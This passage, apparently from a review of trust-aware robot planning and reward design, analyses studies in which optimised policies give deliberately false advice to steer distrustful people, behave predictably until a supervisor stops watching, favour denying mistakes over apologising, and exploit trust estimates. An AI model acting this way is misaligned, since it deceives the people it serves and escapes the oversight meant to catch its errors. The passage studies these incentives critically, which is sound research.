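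The researchers take the last figure as a sign that asking can build trust by making the robot look cautious. Its reported uncertainty, 0.17, is larger than the estimate. Low trust was rare in the data, and the other low-trust figures for hard objects are also imprecise.

The resulting policy never asks for help with easy objects, and asks for help with hard ones unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. This threshold follows almost entirely from the immediate reward. If the person lets the robot try a hard object, the attempt is worth an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. The chance of an interruption lowers this average to 1.175 when trust is high and about 0.54 when it is low. Asking is always worth 1 point, so the two options are worth the same when the probability of high trust is about 0.73.

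Mangalindan and colleagues' policy uses trust mainly to predict interruptions, although they write that it focuses on building trust when trust is low. By their estimates, the expected probability of high trust after the next attempt at the threshold is about 0.74 if the robot tries alone and 0.77 if it asks for help, so future trust has little effect on the decision. Looking only one step ahead would give nearly the same rule.

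In a test with 18 usable participants, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with one that ignored trust (p = 0.0007). The policy without trust never asked for help, because trying a hard object came out at an average of 1.02 points, compared with 1 for asking. With slightly different data it would always have asked, so the test compares the new policy with only one of two nearly equal options. The score of 84 is also hard to explain by trust alone, because a supervisor who never interrupted would average about 81 over the 20 easy and 20 hard objects in the test. Some of the result must come from luck or from people interrupting just before a failure, which the model leaves out.

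Trust rose, although the reward didn't include it. The average trust score on a questionnaire was 44 before the experiment, 44.9 after participants worked with the policy that ignored trust, and 50.7 after they worked with the policy that used it. The difference between the two policies was significant (p = 0.034), but the rise from 44 to 50.7 was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.055).

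*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) later gave the supervisor a second task, tracking a target, and modelled the supervisor's engagement as well as trust. People were most likely to interrupt on difficult objects when trust and engagement were both low, and a policy built on this model beat the baseline for most participants. A policy may not need to model trust explicitly, though. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that decides when to alert an operator, based on the robot's progress and the results of past interventions. In simulation and user studies, the policy improved exploration with fewer alerts and less work for the operator.

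### Building trust to avoid supervision

*Trust-Aware Planning* models a supervisor who can look away, whereas in the examples so far a trusting person still watches the robot. For each task, the robot has a plan that the supervisor expects and a more efficient one that looks wrong to them because they lack information the robot has about the task. A supervisor who sees the more efficient plan may stop it and lose trust. If they aren't watching and learn later that the robot reached its goal, their trust rises.

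The objective contains only costs. Under the policy that minimises them, the robot follows the plan the supervisor expects while trust is low, then switches to the lower-cost plan once trust is high enough that the supervisor rarely checks. In a simulated Mars rover task, this policy's total expected cost starting from the lowest trust level was 179, compared with 416 for a robot that always did what the supervisor expected.

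The researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, for a ten-round game in which they could either monitor the robot or earn extra points on another task. In the last round, trust on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.74 with the two-phase policy and 0.39 with a robot that always used the more efficient plan. Trust rose faster than with either of these when the robot always behaved as expected, but that robot took more resources to supervise and run. The analysis excluded anyone who had monitored three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of the robot. This also excluded people who had stopped checking, whose trust matters most for this policy.

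This approach depends on the robot having a correct model of the task. If the model is wrong, the policy's behavior in the early rounds will have led the only person who could catch the mistake to stop watching. *Trust-Aware Planning* acknowledges this problem and suggests giving the robot some uncertainty about its own model and a large penalty for failures that happen when nobody is watching.

### Trust in an institution

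The aid organisation that Balepur and colleagues simulated in October 2025 deals with 15 households instead of one person, and its policy comes from actual reinforcement learning. As before, households accept deliveries with a probability equal to their trust, the same assumption that *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) makes about workers who receive advice to rest or drink water. Trust is part of the state but not of the reward, which is

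$$(1-c)\times \text{service to households} \;+\; c \times \text{resources saved}$$

The service part averages the quality of deliveries and the share of households that receive anything noticeable. The weight $c$ is how much the organisation cares about saving. After each of 25 rounds, a household's trust $\tau$ changes as follows:

$$\tau \leftarrow 0.5\,\tau + 0.5\,(0.8\,u + 0.2\,f)$$

where $u$ is the average quality of what the household has received and $f$ measures how equally its neighbourhood fared, with 1 meaning perfect equality.

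When $c$ was 0.75 or more, the organisation did well by its own measure by delivering almost nothing, and trust collapsed. Knowing the households' initial trust made the clearest difference at $c = 0.5$, and its direction depended on how trusting the community was:

- In communities with average initial trust below 0.67, the organisation became more successful than one that ignored trust, but fairness and trust did not improve. Balepur and colleagues suspect that it stopped spending on households likely to refuse.
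- In communities with initial trust of 0.67 or more, fairness and trust improved and the organisation became less successful. Here they suspect that it offered everyone better service, which used up resources it wanted to save.

At other values of $c$, the effects were small or inconsistent. Each result averages only five runs, and the shape of the social network varied between runs, so some of the pattern may be noise.

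The trust equation also limits what any policy could achieve. The total quality of deliveries in a round can't exceed 1, so the average over 15 households can't exceed 1/15. Even with perfect equality, average trust settles at no more than 0.8/15 + 0.2, or about 0.25. The weight of initial trust halves every round and is almost zero by the tenth. A community that starts at 0.8 will therefore lose most of its trust whatever the organisation does, and policies differ only in how much trust remains.

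The policy that did best for fairness and trust had to estimate each household's trust from whether it accepted deliveries. Balepur and colleagues credit the policy's estimates, which avoid extremes. A simpler explanation may be that the policy is fairer because it can't tell the households apart as well. Every round, the algorithm they print adds the same amount to both the success count and the failure count for each household, which pulls all the estimates towards one half.

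The researchers also tried a quota that penalised the organisation whenever fewer than half the households received a noticeable service. At $c = 0.25$, the quota helped both the organisation and the households. At $c = 0.5$, it raised fairness and trust but left the organisation worse off. At higher values everyone did worse, because the organisation responded with a few small and unequal deliveries.

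### When more trust is worth having

A policy that uses trust only to earn reward will raise it, lower it or leave it alone, depending on how the person's next decision affects the reward. With the wine glass, if the robot succeeds with probability $p$, letting it carry on earns an average of $3p - 9(1-p) = 12p - 9$ points, and stepping in earns 0. More trust therefore raises the average score if the robot's success rate is above 75%, which gives the robot a reason to start with the bottles. Below 75%, less trust is better. If the person's choice doesn't affect the reward, the policy has no reason to change trust.

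In the table-clearing task, the robot and the person share the same reward, so moving trust in the direction that increases the robot's reward also helps the person decide well. The aid organisation has its own reward. When it cares mainly about saving, it loses very little reward if a household refuses deliveries, and it has no reason to win that household back.

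## Adding trust to the reward

When the task reward gives a policy no reason to win people's trust, a designer can add a *trust term*, which changes the reward at step $k$ to

$$R'_k = R_k + w_k\,g_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the task reward, $g_k$ is some measure of trust, and $w_k$ is its weight. During training, a point from trust counts exactly as much as a point from the task, so the trained policy depends heavily on what $g_k$ measures.

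### What each kind of trust term rewards

| Trust term | What $g_k$ measures | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust level | Estimated trust at this step | Keeping trust high for as many steps as possible |
| Gain bonus | Whether trust has just risen | Raising trust as often as possible |
| Fading bonus | The same, with a weight that shrinks over time | Raising trust early, then concentrating on the task |
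| Stand-in | Behaviour that people are supposed to trust, such as predictability | That behaviour, whether or not people trust it |

A robot rewarded for the trust level earns points at every step just by not losing trust. If trust is 0.8 and its weight is 5, each step adds 4 points. If the time penalty is 3 points per step, a robot that can drag out the job gains a net point for every step it wastes. Rewarding only the trust that remains at the end would remove this incentive.

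Adding trust to the reward would not remove the incentive to cover up mistakes. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how trust changes after a delivery robot fails. In its fitted model, high trust stayed high with probability 0.88 if the robot denied the mistake and 0.67 if it apologised and promised to do better. A robot rewarded for the trust level would therefore prefer denial to this kind of apology. It would have no reason to prefer denial with someone who already distrusted it, because denial never restored low trust.

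Gain bonuses can also reward a robot for losing trust and winning it back. Suppose the bonus is proportional to the rise in trust, with no penalty for a fall. A robot that holds trust steady at 0.8 earns no bonus, while one that lets trust drop to 0.6 and then restores it earns a bonus for the 0.2 rise, and can repeat the cycle. In their 2023 paper, Guo and colleagues avoid this with potential-based shaping, which also subtracts reward when trust falls. Their method can also reward movement towards a chosen level of trust instead of movement upwards. A fixed bonus for every success avoids the problem too, because a robot that always succeeds already collects every bonus and gains nothing by failing.

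### When false advice pays

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) designed a fading bonus to stop a robot from giving false advice in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*. They simulated an earlier version of the rescue mission from the 2023 paper, with 15 sites where the robot advises a simulated person whether to wear protective gear. Trust follows the Beta model, with a weight of 10 for each success and 20 for each failure.

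The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust, as in the later paper. Guo and colleagues compare two trust-behaviour models of what the person does otherwise:

- In the *disuse model*, the person ignores the robot and makes their own decision. They wear the gear with a probability equal to the danger level in an intelligence report they received before the mission.
- In the *reverse-psychology model*, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

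The models differ most when trust is low. A person with no trust behaves as if the robot weren't there in the disuse model, but in the reverse-psychology model is as easy to steer as someone with complete trust, since the robot only has to recommend the wrong thing. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology on each other, which doesn't show that people respond to robots this way.

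The cost of each outcome combines harm to the person with lost time:

| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

A single round shows why the robot would give false advice. This calculation uses the costs from the 2021 paper but does not appear in it, and it ignores later rounds for simplicity. Suppose the probability of a threat is 0.06 and trust is 1/3. The expected cost is 0.06 × 61 + 0.94 × 50 = 50.66 with gear and 0.06 × 110 + 0.94 × 6 = 12.24 without it, so the honest advice is to leave the gear off.

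Under reverse psychology, the person wears the gear despite this honest advice with probability 2/3, for an average cost of 37.85. If the robot falsely recommends the gear, the person leaves it off with probability 2/3, and the average cost falls by about 12.8 points to 25.05.

In the disuse model, the same false advice loses about 12.8 points. It raises the probability that the person wears gear they don't need by 1/3, whatever they would have decided alone, and a third of the 38.42-point difference in cost is 12.8. The saving and the loss are equal only because trust is 1/3 here.

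Under reverse psychology, giving false advice also increases the incentive to give more of it. For someone like the sceptic in the earlier Beta example, one wrong recommendation lowers trust to 0.29, and giving false advice at an identical site would then save 15.8 points. Guo and colleagues found this feedback in the policy that maximises task reward. When trust is near one half, the policy slightly favours lowering it, because failures change trust faster than successes do. Guo and colleagues warn that a real person treated this way may eventually stop using the robot.

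### A bonus that fades too soon

To counter this, Guo and colleagues add a bonus whenever the robot's advice matches what is actually at the site. In round $k$ the bonus is

$$\lambda(k) = \frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}$$

In the example, honest advice turns out to match the site 94% of the time and false advice 6% of the time. Honesty therefore earns an extra 0.88 × $\lambda(k)$ on average. If trust stays at 1/3, this compares with the saving from false advice as follows:

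| Round | Bonus | Expected bonus gained by honesty | Saved by false advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.20 | 26.58 | 12.81 |
| 2 | 21.52 | 18.93 | 12.81 |
| 3 | 14.59 | 12.84 | 12.81 |
| 4 | 9.54 | 8.39 | 12.81 |
| 8 | 1.44 | 1.27 | 12.81 |

Honest advice is better than false advice in the first three rounds, though only barely in round 3, and false advice is better from round 4 on. Nearly three quarters of the mission's available bonus comes in the first three rounds.

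Trust changes over the rounds, so the same bonus can produce an honest robot or a dishonest one, depending on its luck at the first few sites. If the robot's first three recommendations all turn out right, trust rises to 0.44. False advice at a similar site would then save only 4.3 points in round 4, so the robot still does better by being honest. If one of the three turns out wrong, trust is only 0.37, false advice saves 10.1 points, and the robot does better by misleading the person.

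Guo and colleagues' planner also accounts for later rounds, which strengthens the case for honesty early on. When trust is high, honest advice earns both the bonus and the best task reward, so it can be worth giving up some task reward to raise trust. With several sites left, their policy gives honest advice in most states, including some where trust is slightly below one half. At the last site, it still reverses its advice for a person with low trust.

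They then simulated 10,000 missions for each combination of the model the robot assumes and the model the person actually follows. These are the averages for an accurate robot and a person whose initial trust is 0.33. Return excludes the bonus.

| Robot assumes | Person really follows | Return, no bonus | Return, with bonus | Final trust, no bonus | Final trust, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
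| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | −833 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | −763 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 | −877 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | −713 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

If the robot correctly assumes reverse psychology, the bonus lowers return by 65 points. If the robot assumes reverse psychology but the person in fact ignores distrusted advice, the bonus raises return by 46 points, because the false advice was doing harm. When the robot assumes disuse, it has no reason to mislead the person, and the bonus changes almost nothing. The drop in return from −711 to −713 is within the error of the simulation.

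A designer worried about manipulation would probably do better to switch the behaviour model from reverse psychology to disuse than to add this bonus. If the designer doesn't know which model people follow, the averages in the table show that assuming disuse without the bonus gives the highest expected return when fewer than about 47% of people do the opposite of distrusted advice. Above that, assuming reverse psychology without the bonus is best. Assuming reverse psychology with the bonus never gives the highest return, and it produces less trust than assuming disuse without the bonus.

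The final trust of 0.48 is about the most that honest advice can achieve here. Threat probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so even an accurate robot's best guess is right only about three times in four. Fifteen rounds at that rate take the Beta model from 0.33 to 0.48. Judging from the other figures, the robot that assumed reverse psychology was right in about a quarter of rounds without the bonus and about half with it. The bonus removed roughly half of the false advice, and trust with it ended barely above where it started.

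The robot has less incentive to mislead a person who starts with more trust. At an initial trust of 0.67, when the robot correctly assumed reverse psychology, the bonus raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63 and reduced return by only 3 points.

### Advice that looks right afterwards

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) used a similar bonus with real people. Forty-five participants searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone and reported their trust after each house. The drone's planner assumed reverse psychology, and its bonus for a success at site $i$ of $N$ was $w_t\sqrt{N-i}$. Halfway through the search, this bonus still has 71% of its initial value, whereas the bonus in the 2021 simulation had fallen to about 5% by the eighth of 15 sites.

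Every participant worked with the bonus in place, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made the drone more honest or more trusted. As in Guo and Yang's drone study, some people reported low trust throughout, and others' trust swung up and down. Yet the planner counts every success as a gain in trust and awards the same bonus for it, even if the person's trust has hardly changed.

These models also count advice as a success only if it turns out well, and good advice can turn out badly. If an unprotected encounter with a threat did ten times as much harm as in the 2021 mission, gear would be worth wearing whenever the probability of a threat was above about 4%. At a site where that probability was 20%, the robot should recommend gear, but four times out of five there would be no threat and the recommendation would count as a failure.

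Under reverse psychology, the 2021 bonus, which was meant to prevent false advice, could then encourage it even when the person mostly follows the robot. At the first site, recommending no gear would earn an extra 18.1 points of expected bonus. If trust was 0.55, the cautious recommendation would save only 15.5 points of task cost, because the person would do the opposite nearly half the time.

A later simulation shows how caution can reduce trust. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) paired a very risk-averse robot with an equally risk-averse person. Trust was generally low even though the two had the same priorities. The robot chose the action that was best on average, but the person judged each recommendation by its actual outcome, so the robot seemed too cautious when the risk was low.

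In this work, the robot learns how a person weighs health against time and adopts the same weights, again without a trust bonus or reverse psychology. It infers the weights from the person's choices, since someone who doesn't follow its advice usually picks the option that looks better by their own priorities. In simulation, this maintained trust across the whole range of human priorities. In a study with people, it helped trust when the robot started without a good idea of what they valued. The robot can gain trust this way because its advice better fits what the person wants.

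### Rewarding a middle level of trust

More trust is not always better, so a designer can reward the policy for keeping trust within a range. *Optimising Human Trust in Robots* (Alzahrani and Ahmad, 2025) does this in two simulated games with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. In Frozen Lake, a player crosses a four-by-four grid without falling through holes in the ice. In Battleship, the player searches for hidden ships. In both games, a robot recommends each move, and the player either follows the advice or acts alone.

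The algorithm trains the simulated human player, not the robot's advice, so the result is a policy for deciding when to trust a robot rather than one that helps a robot earn trust.

Alzahrani's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction*, gives the rewards in full. It treats trust of 0.40 or below as distrust, trust above 0.70 as over-trust, and the range between them as the target.

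| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct move | +50 |
| Incorrect move | −30 |
| Following right advice or ignoring wrong advice | +20 |
| Ignoring advice while in distrust | −20 |
| Trust stays in the target band | +20 |
| Trust returns to the target band | +50 |
| Trust leaves the target band | −30 |
| Trust is outside the target band | −20 |

The penalties cancel the 50 points for returning to the band, so the player gains nothing by leaving it on purpose. Leaving loses 30 points, being outside loses another 20, and returning earns 50, for a total of zero. Staying in the band for the same two steps earns 40.

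A bigger problem is that the band is the same for every robot. If a robot's advice is right 95% of the time, calibrated trust would be 0.95, but this reward penalises that level as over-trust. A band that rose and fell with the robot's reliability would make more sense.

It's also unclear how the player could control trust at all. Trust moves part of the way towards an experience score after each interaction, as in the three-layered framework. The score is

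$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|P_iC_i - C_iR_i| - A$$

where $P$ stands for performance, $C$ for how far the player follows the advice, $R$ for risk tolerance and $A$ for dislike of ambiguity. According to the thesis, the simulation draws all four at random between 0 and 1. If it does so literally, following or ignoring the advice has no effect on later trust, and the trust points mostly add noise to the reward.

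The reported results don't fit that description easily. If the draws were independent and evenly spread, the experience score would average 1/3 and trust would drift into the distrust band. Yet Alzahrani reports that the player was in the target band in 79% of Frozen Lake episodes and 65% of Battleship episodes. That could happen if each game started inside the band and trust changed slowly, but then the learned policy would explain little of the result.

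Total reward rose during training, reaching 370 in Frozen Lake and 523 in Battleship. These totals combine task points and trust points. A correct move that follows right advice while trust stays in the band earns 90 points, of which only 50 are for the move itself. A rising total may therefore mean better play, better-placed trust or both. The thesis reports no run without the trust terms, which would have tested whether they improved play.

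Over-trust occurred in 25% of Battleship episodes and 9% of Frozen Lake episodes, and Alzahrani reports that the difference is significant (p = 0.011). The reported sample size for the test is 200, although each game ran for at least 2,500 episodes. Alzahrani seems to have treated the percentages as counts from 100 episodes per game. If so, the p-value means very little.

### Expected behaviour as a stand-in

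Designers can avoid estimating trust during training by rewarding a stand-in, which is behaviour that should lead to trust. Responsive dialogue is one possible stand-in, but Heron and Lau found that it was associated with higher trust only when communication worked well enough. It also did not reliably improve accuracy, so a policy rewarded for it might learn only to be pleasant.

Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), use expected behaviour as the stand-in, on the grounds that a robot that keeps surprising people loses their trust. Their policy maximises

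$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{robot}}\,\|\,p_{\text{human}}\big)$$

The first part is the expected return. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the robot's behaviour departs from what a person expects. The divergence is zero if the robot does everything exactly as often as the person expects, and it grows when the robot often does things the person thinks unlikely.

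Suppose a driver expects a car to brake with probability 0.9 and change lanes with probability 0.1, but changing lanes earns one more point than braking. The divergence is 0.11 for always braking and 2.30 for always changing lanes. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.46, always braking scores better, even though the driver may be wrong about which is safer.

The robot can't observe what people expect, so people watch pairs of short clips and say which one they would expect more, rather than which one they like more. The algorithm fits a reward function to these answers and adds it to the task reward. The mathematics also adds two terms that reward randomness, one in the policy and one in the surroundings. Gong and Zhang point out that the second term encourages the robot to favor places where outcomes are more random, because its choices matter less there and are less likely to look wrong.

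Gong and Zhang tested the method on four simulated navigation tasks with simulated observers who had mistaken beliefs about the robot. In two tasks, the observer overestimated the danger of walking near a pit, and the robot took a small detour around it. In the other two, the observer thought the robot would slip on ice but could easily cross sand. The robot took the sandy route that the observer expected when sand only slowed it down, but avoided it when it was likely to get stuck. This is sensible behaviour, although they chose $\lambda$ by hand to bring out such differences.

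The reported scores for meeting expectations are hard to interpret. The best possible score is zero by definition, but most of the published scores are around 90, probably because they include the return. If so, subtracting the return leaves a divergence of about 0.7 for the new method on the first task and 4.9 for a standard method that ignores expectations.

The researchers also ran a small driving study with people recruited online, in which the car ahead slowed suddenly on a sleety road where braking worked poorly. Of the 14 people who helped train the policy, 12 still expected the car it controlled to brake effectively. The policy trained on task reward alone changed lane at once, and the one trained only on human expectations braked and came dangerously close to the car ahead. The policy trained on both braked first and then changed lane. Eleven new people gave it an average rating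 of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 5.0 for the task-only policy and 5.9 for the expectation-only policy (p = 0.037 across the three).

Nobody in the study rated trust, and the braking served largely to match a mistaken belief about the road. *Trust-Aware Planning* has a robot behave as people expect mainly while their trust is low. The reward in *Explicable Policy Search* does not change as trust grows, so the robot keeps giving up task performance to meet people's expectations even after they have come to trust it.

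### Predictability in traffic

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TGLD*, add a trust component to the objective of a self-driving car that has to merge onto a motorway. The method is based on game theory, which models each driver as choosing the best response to the others, and involves no reinforcement learning. The same objective could serve as a reward, though:

$$U = k_{\text{safe}}U_{\text{safe}} + k_{\text{eff}}U_{\text{eff}} + k_{\text{com}}U_{\text{com}} + k_{\text{trust}}U_{\text{trust}}$$

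The first three parts stand for safety, efficiency and comfort. The trust part is a weighted sum of two measures:

- *Low impact on others* is the probability that the other driver responds favourably to the car's move.
- *Predictability* is the probability of the car's most likely action minus that of its second most likely. If these are 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 0.7.

Predictability alone is a weak guide to whether a car deserves trust, since a car that always forces its way in would get a perfect score. The measure of low impact should discourage such driving but may not, because the probability of a favourable response depends on how much better that response is for the other driver than the alternatives. Suppose the car signals early, and the other driver gets a payoff of 1 from yielding and 2 from keeping their speed. The formula gives a 27% chance that they yield. If the car instead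 cuts in, so that yielding gives −1 and keeping speed gives −5, the chance rises to 98%.

If yielding counts as a favourable response, the car scores higher for leaving the driver no good choice. The safety and comfort parts would count against cutting in, so the car might not do it in practice, but the trust part would still encourage it.

The estimate of the driver's trust, which the car uses to decide how much to rely on the driver's cooperation, has a similar weakness. The estimate is the probability that the driver will clearly move forward or clearly drop back, so a driver who speeds up to close the gap counts as trusting the car just as much as one who slows down to let it in.

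Pan and colleagues tested the system with 36 drivers in a simulator and compared it with a version that ignored trust. The trust-aware car merged at higher average speeds, 13–15 metres per second against 11–13 (p < 0.001), and with less jerky motion (p = 0.002). The smallest time gap between vehicles did not differ significantly. Because the other version lacked the whole trust mechanism, the comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding predictability from the effect of estimating the driver's trust. The researchers used drivers' answers to a trust questionnaire after merging to sort the cases into high and low trust, but did not report whether drivers trusted the trust-aware car more.

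## What trust costs in expected return

A policy that pursues trust usually gets a lower task return, as in the table-clearing simulation and, when the robot's model of the person was right, in the 2021 rescue simulation. Those results don't show whether the robots could have gained the same trust while losing less return. To find out, a designer has to treat return and trust as two separate objectives and compare the policies that training could produce.

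### The Pareto front

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it for any number of objectives. Policies A, B and C from the earlier toy example (returns of 100, 96 and 70, trust of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9) are all on the front. A policy with a return of 90 and trust of 0.6 would not be, because B is better on both. A company using that policy could switch to B and gain trust without losing return.

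Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, derived the shape of the Pareto front for problems with a finite number of states and actions. If policies may choose actions at random, the front for two objectives is a chain of straight lines. Each corner is a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, and neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state's action. If the objectives are return and trust, a designer moving along the front therefore gains trust by changing the action in one state at a time, for example from false to honest advice. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the same kind of shape for tasks judged by their average cost.

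### A weight or a limit

A designer can pick a policy from the front with a weighted sum or with a limit on lost return:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + w\,T(\pi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi\; T(\pi)\;\;\text{subject to}\;\; J(\pi) \ge J(\pi^*) - \varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is expected return, $T$ is the trust objective, $w$ is the weight, $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest return, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss.

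To set the weight, the designer has to decide how many points of return a unit of trust is worth. That number depends on the units, so a weight of 20 on a trust scale from 0 to 1 becomes 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Li and colleagues also warn that an objective with much larger numbers can dominate the sum even when its weight is small. With a limit, the designer decides how many points of return they are willing to lose. This is easier for someone who knows the task, but they must first find the highest possible return.

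Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. In one of their examples, it took seven full training runs to find a weight that made a neural network use only half of its parameters, whereas a method that works with the limit directly can do it in one. They add that anyone can check a stated limit, while a developer who lowers a weight can pass it off as routine tuning. They accept weights for softer preferences, and trust could be either a non-negotiable requirement or a softer preference. A company that has promised its customers a minimum level of performance has a limit, whether or not it includes that limit in training.

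A policy can also be on the front without any weight selecting it. Suppose B had a return of 80 instead of 96. It would still be on the front of the three, because A has less trust and C has less return. But A has the highest weighted sum when the weight is below 60, and C has the highest when it is above 60, so no weight selects B, although a permitted loss of 20 points of return would.

Randomising would fill this gap. A company that gave each customer A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6 would average a return of 82 points and a trust score of 0.7, which beats the weaker B. But 40% of its customers would have a robot with a trust score of only 0.4, so the company might still prefer B.

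Even the right weight may not give the same result as a limit. With the original B and a permitted loss of 17 points, the best choice is an even mixture of B and C, with a return of 83 and trust of 0.8. At the matching weight of 130, however, B, C and every mixture of them score 187, so training could end with C, which breaks the limit. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed weight can replace a constraint.

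Limits have weaknesses too. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which is about designing physical structures, gives general theorems showing that every solution on the front can be selected by some limit, but that a limit can also select a solution slightly off the front. For instance, if two policies have equal trust and both respect the limit, the problem doesn't favour the one with more return, so the designer needs a rule for breaking ties.

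The limit also usually applies to the average loss, so a limit of 30 points allows a policy that loses nothing in nine missions and 300 points in the tenth. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), which uses both weights and a limit, notes that both methods usually apply to averages.

### Computing the front

A designer who doesn't want to commit to a weight or a limit can compute the front and choose from it. The obvious way is to train a separate policy for each of many weights, which quickly becomes expensive. Recent methods save work in several ways:

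- Li and colleagues solve one weighted problem to reach a corner of the front, then move along it by testing policies that differ in a single state's action. This finds the whole front exactly, but it requires a complete model of the problem.
- Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *C-MORL*, train a few policies with fixed weights and look for sparse stretches of the front. They then extend the policies there by maximising one return while keeping the others above a threshold. They tested this with up to nine objectives.
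- Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, start with policies already trained on one objective each and blend their recorded experience into new policies. The paper puts the saving in new experience at a factor of up to 1,000 in one place and 100,000 in another.
- Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a single policy that takes the desired trade-off as an input, either as numbers or as a phrase such as "run economically".

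Thakar and colleagues' method would suit a company that trained a robot for performance and only later found that people distrusted it. The company would still need a second policy, trained for trust, to blend with the first.

These methods mostly deal with simulated machines and objectives such as speed and energy use, which a computer can measure exactly. A front between return and trust would use estimates of trust. A policy that exploits the estimator would then appear to gain a lot of trust while giving up little return, and the designer might well choose it.

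### One payment for final trust

Guo and colleagues decided against computing the front in their 2023 paper, because it can take a lot of computation and someone still has to choose a policy from it. They start with a permitted loss and design a trust term that can't cost more than that. The term is a form of *potential-based shaping*. It uses a *potential* $\Phi$, a fixed function of the state, which here includes the person's trust. When the state changes from $s$ to $s'$, the robot receives

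$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over two rounds, the discounted total is

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_1)$$

The two terms in $\Phi(s_2)$ cancel. The same thing happens at every intermediate state in a longer mission, so over $N$ rounds the sum *telescopes* to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma^{\,n-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_n)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_{N+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

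The policy can't change the first state, so $-\Phi(s_1)$ is the same for every policy. The remaining term rewards trust only at the end of the mission. If trust falls and then recovers, this affects the robot's return only through its effect on the task.

This makes it easy to bound the lost return. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected task return of a policy, $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest task return, and $\pi'$ the policy with the highest total once the trust term is included. Since $\pi'$ has the highest total,

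$$V(\pi') + \gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})] \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) + \gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]$$

Rearranging gives

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi') \;\le\; \gamma^N\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]\Big)$$

The best policy under the new reward therefore never gives up more task return than it gains from the potential at the end of the mission. The loss stays within $\varepsilon$ if the potential varies by at most $\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon$ across all the states in which the mission could end. Guo and colleagues note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so other trust terms may also keep the loss within $\varepsilon$.

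### Tasks that never end

In a task with no end, the final potential term shrinks towards zero if the potential is bounded, leaving only $-\Phi(s_1)$, which is the same for every policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, $\gamma^N$ is 0.35 after 10 rounds and 0.005 after 50.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping then leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the proof in a few lines. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes it to

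$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of added reward can change the optimal policy in some problems.

In an endless task, then, a potential-based trust term may help the robot learn faster, but it can't make the best policy any more trusted. Guo and colleagues' method works because the mission ends and the potential at the end isn't zero. Programmers often set that final potential to zero on purpose. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives this as the standard convention, which keeps shaping from altering the goal. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) likewise treats the reward left over from a nonzero final potential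 as a problem, because the final state depends on the policy. Following the convention in the rescue robot would remove its whole incentive to be trusted.

### Three points for each success

Guo and colleagues use a potential proportional to $\alpha$, the person's accumulated good experience in the Beta model:

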